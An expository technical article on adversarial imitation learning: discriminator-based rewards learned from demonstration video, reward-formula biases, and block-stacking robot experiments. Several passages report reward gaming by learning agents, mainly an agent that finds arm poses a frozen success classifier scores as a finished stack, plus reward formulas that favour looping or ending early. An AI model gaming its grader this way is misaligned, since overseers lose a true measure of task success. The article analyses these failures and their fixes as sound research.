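# Adversarial goal recognizers learned from demonstration video, and whether they can replace hand-written rewards

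## How a classifier trained against an agent can serve as its reward

A goal recognizer is a classifier, usually a neural network, that takes an image from a robot's camera and outputs a score for whether the task is done. Roboticists want such classifiers because a robot that learns by trial and error needs something to grade its attempts, and the usual grader is code hand-written for each new task. Code that checks whether a red block sits on a blue one needs both blocks' positions. A simulator can supply those exactly, but a camera in a real room supplies only pixels.

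An adversarial goal recognizer learns to judge success from recordings of the task rather than from a hand-written reward. The classifier uses demonstrations, usually video, as positive examples and the agent's latest experience as negative examples, so it keeps changing as the agent improves.

Whether such a classifier has replaced the hand-written reward depends on where else rewards or success labels were used. A team may train its robot without a hand-written reward but have used one earlier to train the machine that produced the demonstrations. It may also have people label attempts as successes or failures during training. Either weakens the claim that the classifier replaced the reward, but using success labels only to evaluate the final result does not.

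### Sparse and dense rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Learning from Observation*, a survey of the field by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), gives the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number such as 0.99 that makes later rewards count slightly less. An episode is one run of the task, from start to finish or to a time limit.

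A task reward is a reward that comes from hand-written code or from sensors. It is sparse if it stays at zero until the task is complete, and dense if it also gives credit for partial progress. Sparse rewards are easy to write but hard to learn from. Suppose an untrained robot lifts a block by luck in 1 of every 100 attempts, and sets it on another block in 1 of every 100 lifts. It then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. At 20 seconds an attempt, the first success takes about 56 hours on average, and there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail. Every failed attempt scores zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one above another. A dense reward that gave credit for lifting would produce its first signal after roughly half an hour.

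Exploration is the problem of finding useful behaviour before any reward guides the agent toward it. A dense reward makes this easier, but someone has to decide what counts as progress, how to measure it, and how much weight to give each part.

### The adversarial loop

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to output the demonstrator's action in each situation. It works well only with plenty of data, because a small mistake takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its next guess is even worse.

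Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a way round this, which they took from image generation. Two years earlier Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had trained two networks against each other: a generator that produces fake images and a discriminator that estimates whether an image is real. Ho and Ermon put a policy in the generator's place. Their loop runs as follows:

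1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Update the discriminator D on these recordings and on the demonstrations, pushing its output towards 1 for demonstration data and towards 0 for agent data.
3. Turn D's output on each of the agent's steps into a reward, and use reinforcement learning to shift the policy a little towards the steps that earned more.
4. Go back to step 1. The changed policy now supplies new negative examples.

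(Ho and Ermon themselves use the opposite labels, with D near 1 for the agent, and so do several later papers. Their formulas look reversed for that reason alone.)

In image generation, the training algorithm can calculate how each pixel affects the discriminator's output and work backwards from there to correct the generator directly. It cannot do this for a robot, because the robot's actions affect the next camera image through the physical world, which the algorithm cannot differentiate. The discriminator's output therefore reaches the policy only as a reward, and the agent has to find out by trial which actions raise it.

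Ho and Ermon tested the loop on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. On the harder tasks, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however few demonstrations it was given. On the humanoid task, it matched the demonstrator, while behavioural cloning stayed under 60%. The learner never received the tasks' own reward, but Ho and Ermon had used that reward to train the demonstrators by reinforcement learning. Their experiment shows that imitation can work without a task reward once good demonstrations exist, but it does not address where those demonstrations come from.

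The method needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note that 200 recorded steps from four demonstrations can be enough, while the agent may need as many as 25 million steps of its own. They cut the practice by a factor of about ten on average by storing past experience in a replay buffer and training both the policy and the discriminator from it. Nearly any version meant for a real robot needs some reduction of this kind.

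### What the discriminator measures

Hold the agent fixed for a moment and consider the best discriminator anyone could train against it. Write p_demo(s) for how often an observation s turns up in the demonstrations and p_agent(s) for how often it turns up in the agent's data, and let training draw equally from both. The training objective is the average of log D(s) over demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D(s)) over agent data. An ideal D can take any value at any observation, so the problem splits into a separate small one for each s: choose y = D(s) to maximise

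p_demo(s) · log y + p_agent(s) · log(1 − y).

The slope of this expression is p_demo(s)/y − p_agent(s)/(1 − y). Setting it to zero and solving for y gives the result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for images:

D(s) = p_demo(s) / (p_demo(s) + p_agent(s)).

D measures how much more common an observation is in the demonstrations than in the agent's current behaviour, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls a local density ratio. The formula has no term for success, so the score for the same finished tower depends on how often the agent's frames show one. Suppose a finished tower appears in 20% of the demonstration frames. If it appears in only 0.1% of a beginner's frames, it scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.001), or 0.995. The score falls to 0.5 once the tower appears as often in the agent's frames as in the demonstrator's, and to 0.25 if the agent then stays in front of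 its tower for 60% of its frames.

The formula causes problems when the classifier is meant to recognize goals. A hand reaching towards a block can score as high as a finished tower if reaching is common in the demonstrations and the agent rarely does it. A difference in lighting can decide the score by itself, because the classifier can use any detail that separates the two sets of data, including details unrelated to the task, called spurious features. When imitation is perfect, D equals 1/2 everywhere and no longer separates finished from unfinished tasks. A designer can partly address these problems by using only frames of the finished task as positive examples, which is the idea behind the second discriminator in one of the block-stacking experiments, but the score still depends on what the agent is doing.

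Under ideal conditions, the loop guarantees that the agent visits the same situations and takes the same actions as the demonstrator, equally often. Ho and Ermon show that with the best discriminator at every step, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and demonstrator's distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two coincide. An agent that exactly matches a successful demonstrator will succeed too, but when the match is imperfect, a closer resemblance does not always mean more success. Training from a replay buffer weakens the link between resemblance and success a little further, because p_agent then describes a mixture of all the agent's past policies. Kostrikov and colleagues knew of a correction but judged it likely to be noisy, and they got good results without it.

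### Learning from video

Ho and Ermon's discriminator takes pairs of a situation and an action as input. A video of somebody stacking blocks doesn't record actions in this sense, such as motor commands or joint torques. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, removed the need for them by training the discriminator on transitions, meaning a situation and the one that follows it. They reasoned that an imitator needs to have the same effect on the world as the demonstrator, but can use different commands to produce it. The agent still chooses its own actions, and reinforcement learning finds the ones that bring about the right transitions.

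In the video version, the discriminator received stacks of three consecutive greyscale frames, since a single frame does not show speed. The resulting agents performed worse than the demonstrators, which had learned from exact simulator measurements, but about as well as agents that learned from the same kind of images with the task reward. This suggests that the shortfall came from working from pixels and had little to do with the missing reward.

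That comparison is encouraging, but the videos were an easy test. They showed the same simulated body that the learner controlled, moved by policies that Torabi and colleagues had trained on the task reward. The paper's opening mentions the many online videos of people performing tasks, but its experiments don't use any. Burnwal and colleagues explain why such videos might work. Because the learner has no actions to match, the demonstrator can be a machine with different dynamics, or a person.

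Leaving actions out of the discriminator's input seems to hurt performance little, even when they are available. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks while varying some fifty design choices. Discriminators without actions did almost as well as those with them, and did better on a door-opening task with human demonstrations. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list the rise of action-free methods among the field's main recent trends.

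### From a score to a reward

There are several common ways to turn D, a number between 0 and 1, into a reward in step 3 of the loop. In the notation above, Ho and Ermon use −log(1 − D). The log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and equals log(p_demo/p_agent) when the discriminator is ideal.

| Reward | Possible values | at D = 0.1 | at D = 0.5 | at D = 0.9 |
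|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | never positive | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | any | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All four rise with D, so they rank single observations identically. But an agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, which stops growing when the episode ends, so the sign of the reward matters a great deal.

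A reward derived from a discriminator can favour a detour over the direct route, as Kostrikov and colleagues show with a toy task. The demonstrator goes from place 1 to place 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the demonstrator's moves and half of the agent's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.5. The move to the goal is half of the demonstrator's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations, so its D is 0. With −log(1 − D), these become rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44, because the detour collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice. For an idealised longer task, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) calculate in *Addressing reward bias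 in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that looping forever returns more than finishing for any γ above about 0.62.

A reward that is never positive has the opposite effect and can favor ending the episode early. Suppose a task takes ten good steps, each with D = 0.6, and knocking the block off the table ends the episode in a single step with D = 0.1. Under log D, the ten good steps total −5.1 and the accident scores −2.3, so the agent earns more by having the accident. The log-odds reward ranks them correctly, with +4.1 for the task and −2.2 for the accident. But it fails early in training, when the discriminator can easily pick out the agent's data. If D is 0.2 on all ten steps, they total −13.9, and the agent again earns more by ending the episode at once.

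These effects are large in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for everything, so that it carried no information, and trained a simulated one-legged hopper with −log(1 − D). The hopper reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, because its episode ends when it falls and a constant positive reward therefore favors staying upright. On a simulated arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Jena and colleagues found the opposite effect in small grid-world tasks. An agent given a constant reward of log 0.5 and no demonstrations solved the easiest task every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. Across their five tasks, −log(1 − D) succeeded in 0 to 3% of trials, log D in 83 to 100%, and the log-odds in 91 to 100%.

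The formula that converts the discriminator's output D into a reward can itself act as a hand-written reward. Someone who picks −log(1 − D) for a walking robot and log D for a reaching task favors long episodes in the first case and short ones in the second, using knowledge of the task that did not come from the demonstrations. A good result is therefore weak evidence for the learned part of the reward until someone compares it with a run that uses the same formula and an uninformative discriminator.

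Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by having the discriminator score the end of the episode too. They add an artificial "episode over" state to both the demonstrations and the agent's data, and the agent receives the learned reward for that state from then on, where earlier methods implicitly gave zero. With this change, the arm learned both of its tasks. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis on a larger scale: −log(1 − D) clearly outperformed the alternatives on tasks with variable episode length, but the advantage disappeared once they added the extra state. After that, the log-odds did best with demonstrations from trained policies, and −log(1 − D) did best with demonstrations from people. They ranked every configuration by its task reward, so a team without a task reward could not have tuned its system in the same way.

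Jena and colleagues object that the remedy treats all endings alike. In one of their tasks, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. Their version of the method opened the red door in 26% of trials, compared with 97% for the plain log-odds. This matters for manipulation, where dropping an object may end an episode just as finishing the task does. A simpler fix is to give every episode the same length, which removes the bias because no behaviour can change how many rewards are summed.

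The problem persists when episodes have to end early. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) describes simulated drivers whose average reward was negative because the discriminator was usually right. As the discriminator improved, the drivers had less reason to avoid a crash. The paper's fix is an offset that adjusts itself to keep the average reward at a target set by a person. This restores a bonus for survival.

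### Letting a program search for the formula

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, handed the choice of formula to an automatic search. They started from four known formulas, written as short programs, and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine and alter pairs of them. For each new candidate they trained a policy from scratch on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour lay from the demonstrator's. The best candidates became parents of the next generation. After 200 candidates and three hours the winner was

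r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1],

where x is the log-odds. Since sigmoid(x) is just D, the formula simplifies to D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²), a curve that stays between 0 and 1 and lies almost flat at the bottom. The flat part appears to be what helps. Chirra and colleagues associate x = −2, or D of about 0.12, with nearly random behaviour. There the new formula pays less than 1% of what it pays at D = 0.5, whereas −log(1 − D) still pays 18%. Plain D, which they tried as a reward for comparison, did worse than the full formula.

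On the game used for the search, the new formula brought behaviour 20% closer to the demonstrator's than −log(1 − D) did and raised the score by 12.5%. It also did better on two other games and, on most measures, on simulated walking and reaching tasks. However, it beat −log(1 − D) in only three of the five settings tested for keeping the discriminator stable. It also lacks the theoretical backing of the older formulas, because it does not correspond to any known measure of distance between distributions.

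The new reward may not suit goal recognizers, because it is never negative and so favours long episodes, as −log(1 − D) does. Chirra and colleagues searched for it on a game where staying alive earns points, which probably helped formulas of that kind to win. Their walking and reaching tasks all ran for a fixed 1,000 steps, and they did not try the reward on a task such as stacking, where the episode may end as soon as the agent succeeds. The search needed no task reward, only a comparison with demonstrations, but those demonstrations again came from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

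## Stacking blocks from video and a sparse reward

Most of the experiments above took their demonstrations from policies already trained on a task reward. For *Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary* (2018), a submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind instead collected 500 demonstrations from people. The operators steered a simulated Jaco, a lightweight robot arm with three fingers, to stack one block on another. The agent had to learn the same task, and its discriminator received only the video, without the operators' commands.

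The agent still received a hand-written sparse task reward of 1.0 for a stack and 0 otherwise. For comparison, Reed and colleagues trained another agent on a dense, staged reward that rises through 0, 0.125, 0.25, 1.0 and 1.25 as an attempt gets further. Writing such a reward requires someone to define four stages and assign a value to each. The sparse reward needs only one definition, so the experiment tests whether video can replace the other three. The stack check still relies on the simulator's exact block positions.

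### Adding the two rewards together

After each action the agent receives

R = α · R_task + (1 − α) · D(s′),

where s′ is the observation that follows the action and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Reed and colleagues used D itself as the imitation reward, the simplest of the formulas in the previous section. Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so R does too.

In an example with α = 0.5, R_task is zero until the first stack, so only D can rank one attempt above another. If D scores waving at empty air 0.1 and gripping a block 0.6, the agent earns 0.05 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Later, when the agent matches the demonstrators, an ideal D outputs 0.5 for every observation, which adds 0.25 to every reward. A stack then earns 0.75 and anything else earns 0.25. So D guides exploration at the start, and the task reward still favors success once D scores success and failure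 the same.

The choice of α matters because resemblance can pay better than success. Compare a frame with a finished stack, which the discriminator scores D_s, and a frame without one, which it scores D_h. The stack earns more in that step only if

α / (1 − α) > D_h − D_s.

The right-hand side cannot exceed 1, so the inequality always holds when α is above 0.5. With α = 0.1, the left-hand side is only 0.11. An agent that hovers over a block at D = 0.9 then earns 0.81 per step, while one that sits beside its finished tower at D = 0.5 earns 0.55. A small α lets the video guide more of the exploration, but it also increases the incentive to hover instead of finishing the tower.

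Two programs share the work. An actor gathers experience:

1. Choose an action with the current policy and carry it out.
2. Score the new camera image with D.
3. Store the step in the replay buffer.
4. Start a new episode if D has fallen below 0.1 or time has run out.

Meanwhile a learner trains the networks:

1. Update D on frames from the demonstrations and the replay buffer.
2. Draw steps from the replay buffer and update the value network, also called the critic, which predicts the return the agent can expect.
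3. Use the value network's predictions to improve the policy, and pass the new networks to the actor.

The agent did not need to be pretrained with behavioural cloning, start episodes partway through a demonstration, or follow any single recording step by step.

### Why 128 weights can be enough

The "minimal adversary" of the title is a discriminator with one layer and as few as 128 weights. It takes 128 numbers that describe an image, called features, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

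D(s) = sigmoid(w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₁₂₈φ₁₂₈(s)).

All the difficulty of seeing therefore moves into the features φ. Reed and colleagues compared four inputs for the discriminator:

- Raw pixels, from which a deep discriminator has to learn its own features.
- Random projections, which compress the image with fixed random weights that nobody trains.
- Contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys. Doing this well requires features that capture how a scene develops.
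- Features from inside the value network, which the agent has to train anyway.

A deep discriminator on raw pixels fails because it can tell the agent's frames from the recorded ones even when the agent does the task correctly. If each of the 500 recordings held just 100 frames, there would be 50,000 positive examples, and a large network can come close to memorizing them. When the agent then does something right, its frame still differs in small ways from every recorded one, so the discriminator scores it near zero. If a good grasp gets a reward of 0.002 and a wild swing gets 0.001, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The formula in the previous section also implies that if no observation appears in both sets of data, the ideal D is exactly 0 on everything the agent does.

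A one-layer discriminator with 128 weights cannot memorize on that scale, because it can fit arbitrary labels for at most 128 images. With more images, it has to use a direction in feature space along which demonstration frames generally differ from the agent's. A new frame then gets a score similar to those of frames with similar features, so an agent that has nearly gripped the block earns nearly as much as one that has gripped it, as it would under a useful dense reward.

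The small discriminator depends entirely on its features. If they omit the blocks' positions, no choice of weights will recover them, and if they include an irrelevant detail such as the lighting, one weight is enough to exploit it. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call such spurious associations a critical vulnerability of adversarial imitation. Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2018), in *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed doing without separate features and imitating raw video directly. They objected that earlier methods first extracted features from the video and then needed a hand-crafted step to estimate the reward.

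The value-network option is also a problem for anyone who wants to remove the hand-written reward, because the network learns to predict future R, which includes the task reward. Once the agent starts to stack blocks, the hand-written stack check affects the discriminator's input features as well as adding its own term to R. Random projections and contrastive predictive coding use no reward, so a discriminator built on them is a cleaner test of what video alone contributes.

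### Ending hopeless attempts early

The actor abandons an episode when D falls below 0.1. For an ideal discriminator, this happens when

p_demo / (p_demo + p_agent) < 0.1, which means p_agent > 9 · p_demo.

The episode ends once the agent reaches an observation that is more than nine times as common in its own data as in the demonstrations.

An untrained agent moves its arm into positions that no demonstrator took, and the episode ends almost at once. The agent therefore practices mostly near the start of the task, where its frames still resemble the recordings. As it learns to reach for the block, episodes last long enough for it to try gripping, and later lifting. The rule thus produces a curriculum of gradually harder exercises without anyone having to define the stages. It also keeps long stretches of useless movement out of the replay buffer, so the discriminator's negative examples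 increasingly come from attempts that look almost right.

The agent also loses reward when an episode stops early, because R is never negative. An agent that earns 0.25 per step and has 200 steps left gives up a return of about 22 at γ = 0.99. The survival bonus that caused trouble in the previous section is useful here, since the agent survives by staying close to what the demonstrators did. Loitering can also end the episode. If the agent hovers over a block in 60% of its frames and the demonstrators did so in 5% of theirs, the ideal score for those frames is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08, which is low enough to stop the episode.

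The same arithmetic can also count against a successful agent. If the demonstrators stopped recording soon after the block was in place, finished towers might make up only 5% of their frames, and a skilled agent that spends most of its time beside a tower would also fall below the threshold. Recording the finished stack for longer reduces this risk.

### How well it worked

After training, the agent with video and the sparse reward stacked the blocks in 94% of attempts. With the sparse reward alone, the agent failed to learn the task. With the staged reward, it made progress, but much more slowly than the agent with video. Behavioural cloning, which needs the operators' actions as well as the images, succeeded far less often. The paper gives its success rate as about 29% in one place and about 15% in another.

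The failure of the sparse reward also helps rule out the previous section's suggestion that the agent succeeds because of the reward formula and not the learned discriminator. If D were a constant 0.5, the score would never drop below 0.1, so no episode would end early and every step would earn the same extra reward. In episodes of equal length, this wouldn't change which behaviour earns the most, so the agent would in effect be learning from the sparse reward alone. The agent must therefore have succeeded because of what the discriminator learned from the video.

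Reed and colleagues also varied the depth of the discriminator, the use of early ending and the number of demonstrations, from 60 to 500. These comparisons concern the imitation half of the reward. To examine whether the agent can do without the stack check, the researchers used a second discriminator.

Three of the four hand-written stage definitions were no longer needed, but the remaining one was the hardest to compute from a camera. People also had to record demonstrations. At half a minute each, 500 demonstrations take about four hours, compared with days for tuning a staged reward. But a programmer who already has a working staged reward gains only the faster learning.

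### Later discriminators that share the agent's features

*Imitation Learning from Pixel Observations for Continuous Control* (2021) later gave the discriminator features from the value network in one of several methods that reached the demonstrators' level on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that balance, walk and run. Scores go up to about 1,000 and come from each task's own reward, which the learner does not see during training.

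*Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared two discriminators on nine of these tasks, one with its own image network and one that shares an image network with the policy. After a million steps, the shared version scored at least twice as high on every task. It reached 953 against 63 on Walker Walk, where a two-legged figure has to walk, and 747 against 5 on Hopper Stand, where a one-legged figure has to stay upright. At 500,000 steps, however, it was not yet ahead on the hardest hopping task.

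These results fit the account of why a deep discriminator on pixels fails, but Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards*, got very different scores with the same kind of discriminator. It reached 945 on Walker Walk and 762 on Hopper Stand. They used the log-odds reward, whereas Wang and colleagues used −log(1 − D). They also shifted the training images at random by a few pixels and added a gradient penalty, which penalizes sharp changes in the discriminator's output when the image changes slightly. The two papers differ in too many ways to credit any one of these choices, but together they show that a deep discriminator on pixels can work if something else restrains it.

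However, it remained unstable. Between 500,000 and a million steps, its score fell from 693 to 367 on a pole-balancing task and from 547 to 110 on Finger Spin, where a finger must keep an object turning. On three of the seven tasks, maps of the image regions that most affected its output highlighted the background.

Liu and colleagues also object to shared features. The value network learns from the discriminator's rewards, and the discriminator learns from the value network's features. Both start from scratch, so early errors in either can cause errors in the other. The value-network option of 2018 has the same problem, although there the sparse reward gave the value network one fixed training signal once the first stacks had appeared.

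### Scoring an image patch by patch

Their alternative is a patch discriminator, which outputs a 39 × 39 grid of scores instead of a single number. Each score depends only on a square 22 pixels wide within an 84 × 84 image. The training procedure labels every patch of a demonstration as 1 and every patch of agent data as 0. It converts each score to a reward and averages the 1,521 rewards. In one version, the agent also earns a bonus when its pattern of patch scores resembles the demonstrator's average pattern.

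The table gives the scores that Liu and colleagues report, with the bonus version in the patch column.

| Task | Whole image, 500,000 steps | Whole image, 1 million | Shared features, 1 million | Patches, 1 million | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 693 | 367 | 844 | 833 | 859 |
| Cheetah Run | 335 | 791 | 646 | 691 | 890 |
| Finger Spin | 547 | 110 | 826 | 943 | 976 |
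| Hopper Stand | 729 | 762 | 676 | 803 | 939 |
| Walker Stand | 865 | 824 | 886 | 972 | 970 |
| Walker Walk | 455 | 945 | 952 | 960 | 961 |
| Quadruped Run | 265 | 354 | 331 | 416 | 547 |

The paper reports average gains of 131% over the whole-image discriminator and 11% over shared features at a million steps. Most of the first gain comes from Finger Spin, where the whole-image версion had collapsed, and without that task it is about 26%. The whole-image discriminator still did best on Cheetah Run. Wang and colleagues also found that using patches nearly doubled training time and memory use compared with a plain discriminator.

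Patch size also limits the recognizer's capacity. When Liu and colleagues scored every pixel separately, the agent did not learn a good policy, presumably because one pixel contains little information about posture. With squares 50 pixels wide, training became extremely unstable. Scoring an image by its highest patch score instead of the average tended to fail, as one would expect when a single convincing patch can give the whole image a top score.

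Averaging the reward over patches suits running and walking, where the whole body moves, but may suit stacking less well. Suppose the difference between a block on the tower and a block beside it affects 30 patches, and the log-odds reward of each rises by 2. The average over all 1,521 patches rises by only 0.04. In a goal recognizer, the patches that show the table and the arm could easily outweigh the few that show whether the task is done.

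### Altering the images

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of each image, such as shifted, cropped or brightened ones, so that the network cannot rely on exact pixel values. Its effect on discriminators has been mixed. Wang and colleagues report that on Hopper Stand, random shifts raised the shared-feature agent's score from 602 to 676, while blanking out random rectangles lowered it to 530.

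Across six tasks at 500,000 steps, they conclude that augmentation does not help much by itself, and they report an average drop of 40.4% excluding one task where it helped greatly. But 40.4% is the sum of the changes on the other five tasks, and the average drop is about 8%. Five of the six scores with augmentation, including the spread between runs, are also identical to those Liu and colleagues had published for their own shared-feature agent. The comparison therefore seems to mix two implementations and is weak evidence about augmentation.

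Wang and colleagues get more from augmentation by adding a contrastive loss, which trains the image network to give two altered copies of the same frame similar features and different frames dissimilar ones. A second loss groups demonstration frames together. As the agent improves, its frames should come to resemble those in the group, so the loss treats each agent frame as demonstration-like with a probability that rises from 0.3 to 0.5 during training. At 500,000 steps, the method beat the other adversarial methods in their main comparison on all nine tasks, but on three it trailed behavioural cloning, which had access to the demonstrator's actions.

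Augmentation becomes more important when the demonstrations and the agent's camera show different scenes. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, filmed simulated demonstrators under one kind of lighting and trained the agent under another. Their discriminator receives features from an image network that learns from the value network's errors and from a contrastive loss. For two altered copies i and j of the same short clip, the loss is

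−log [ exp(sim(i, j)/η) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k)/η) ],

where sim measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction, η controls how strictly the loss treats small differences, and k runs over every other clip in the batch, including j. Take a batch with one true partner and two unrelated clips. If all three are equally similar to i, the loss is log 3, or 1.10. With η = 0.1, it falls below 0.001 when the partner's similarity is 0.9 and the others' is 0.1. Brightening one copy and darkening the other therefore pushes the network to drop brightness from its features.

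This agent scored 895 with the changed lighting. Its predecessor, which used the same augmentation but no contrastive loss, scored 65, and a patch discriminator scored 18. The patch discriminator had worked well in matching scenes but was nearly useless here, because a change in lighting alters every patch. When the appearance changed more extensively, the agent's score dropped to 509 and varied widely between runs, though it stayed ahead of the others.

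The improvement depended on letting the value network's errors train the image network. When Giammarino and colleagues stopped this, the agent failed even in the easiest setting. Contrastive learning could remove differences in lighting, but it did not by itself keep the information the task required. Augmenting the images used to train and apply the discriminator lowered performance, so they augmented images only when training the value and image networks.

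The type of augmentation had to match the difference between the scenes. Brightness changes worked for the lighting test, while a general mixture of brightness, colour and geometric changes did poorly. Someone therefore has to know in advance how the videos will differ from the robot's view. This is less work than writing a reward, but it requires knowledge that the demonstrations do not provide.

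### Changing the kind of discriminator

One method, described in a survey by Burnwal and colleagues, replaces the usual classifier with a diffusion model as the discriminator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to data, and it does this best on data like its training examples, so the size of its errors can measure how closely new data resembles those examples. According to the survey, the resulting reward is steadier and more informative than an ordinary discriminator's and leads to better policies.

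*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the difference between agent and demonstrator is measured, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes its maximum value whenever two sets of data do not overlap, however far apart they are. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set would have to move to become the other, so it still falls as a poor agent gets closer to the demonstrator. Two situations with similar raw observations can be many actions apart, so the method first learns a feature space where distances reflect how situations follow one another, using a small set of random behaviour. Its agents matched the demonstrator from one or a few recordings, but the method works from simulator states and has not yet shown the same result with pixels.

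A discriminator can classify more accurately without providing a better reward. *TAD* (2026), which uses a discriminator to train robot policies from a teacher's recordings, points to cases where discriminator accuracy and task success diverge. For example, the pixel discriminators of 2018 separated the two sets of frames so well that the agent could learn little from their output.

### Sparse rewards in later work

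The closest successor to the block-stacking set-up is a second experiment by Giammarino and colleagues, in which a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail and turns a pen. They also add a video reward to a sparse task reward, but without α to weight the two terms: R_task − log(1 − D). Their video reward has no upper limit, whereas the 2018 formula caps the reward for resemblance at 1 − α.

When the demonstration videos had different colours from the agent's view, the contrastive version scored 160 on the door task and 178 on the hammer task, against 96 and 103 for its predecessor. On the pen task the two scored about the same, at 62 and 59. Both agents received the sparse reward and readings from the hand's own sensors, and the main comparison does not include an agent with the sparse reward alone. This comparison therefore shows that one way of using video works better than another,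 but it does not show how much of the skill came from the video, as the failed sparse-reward run did for block stacking.

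## Stacking blocks with no task reward

The agent that stacked blocks in 94% of attempts still depended on the simulator's stack check. Reed and colleagues needed a replacement for R_task to remove that dependence, because D also rewards earlier parts of the task, such as reaching for a block, and does not single out a finished stack.

### A frozen classifier and its blind spots

Reed and colleagues first tried a frozen classifier, which they trained to recognize success before the agent started learning and then left unchanged. This is the simplest substitute for the stack check. It gives each image a single reward that never changes, so the agent has a fixed target. Researchers can also measure its accuracy on new images before the robot makes its first attempt.

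This approach failed because the agent found images that scored as success although neither block sat on the other. A classifier learns from a limited set of images, and its output on anything very different is close to arbitrary. Reinforcement learning searches through such images. When an odd arm position happens to score well, the algorithm makes that position more frequent, just as it would a real stack. The agent cannot set pixels directly and, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out, has to produce the deceptive images physically. But an arm and two loose blocks can produce a great many images.

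When success is rare, a frozen classifier can be right 99.9% of the time and still give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose a robot stacks by luck in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and the classifier wrongly passes 1 of every 1,000 failures. In 10,000 attempts, the robot earns about eleven rewards, and ten of them are false positives. This means 91% of the rewards that first shape the policy are for failures.

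According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a designer who freezes the classifier before training the robot can avoid such exploitation only by supplying negative examples from the entire range of situations the robot could reach. Nobody can collect all of those in advance when the input is camera images. The negative examples that matter are the failures the agent will eventually try, and the easiest way to get them is from the agent's own attempts.

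### A second discriminator for the end of the task

Reed and colleagues therefore replaced the frozen classifier with an adversarial goal recognizer, D_goal. Like D, it is a one-layer discriminator on top of image features. Its positive examples are frames from the last third of each demonstration, when the stack is usually finished or nearly so. Its negative examples are the agent's own data, and it keeps learning for as long as the agent does. The reward becomes

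R = α · D_goal(s′) + (1 − α) · D(s′), with α = 0.5.

Suppose the agent discovers that folding its arm into a corner earns a D_goal of 0.9. The loop responds as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning makes the folded arm more common.
2. Images of it fill the replay buffer, where they count as negative examples.
3. No goal frame looks like them, so the next updates push their score towards 0.
4. The agent loses its reason to fold the arm and tries something else.

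A behaviour can keep a high score only if the images it produces resemble the ends of the demonstrations. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, includes a classifier that works on the same principle. SERL adds every state the policy visits to the negative examples and updates the classifier after each round of learning.

D still guides exploration, as it did alongside the sparse reward, because a beginner's frames all get a D_goal near zero.

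This set-up relies less on hand-written reward than most of the experiments described so far. People provided the demonstrations, and nobody labelled the agent's attempts during training. The simulator's stack check only measured success afterwards. The value network learned from the two discriminators' scores, so its features could no longer carry information from the stack check.

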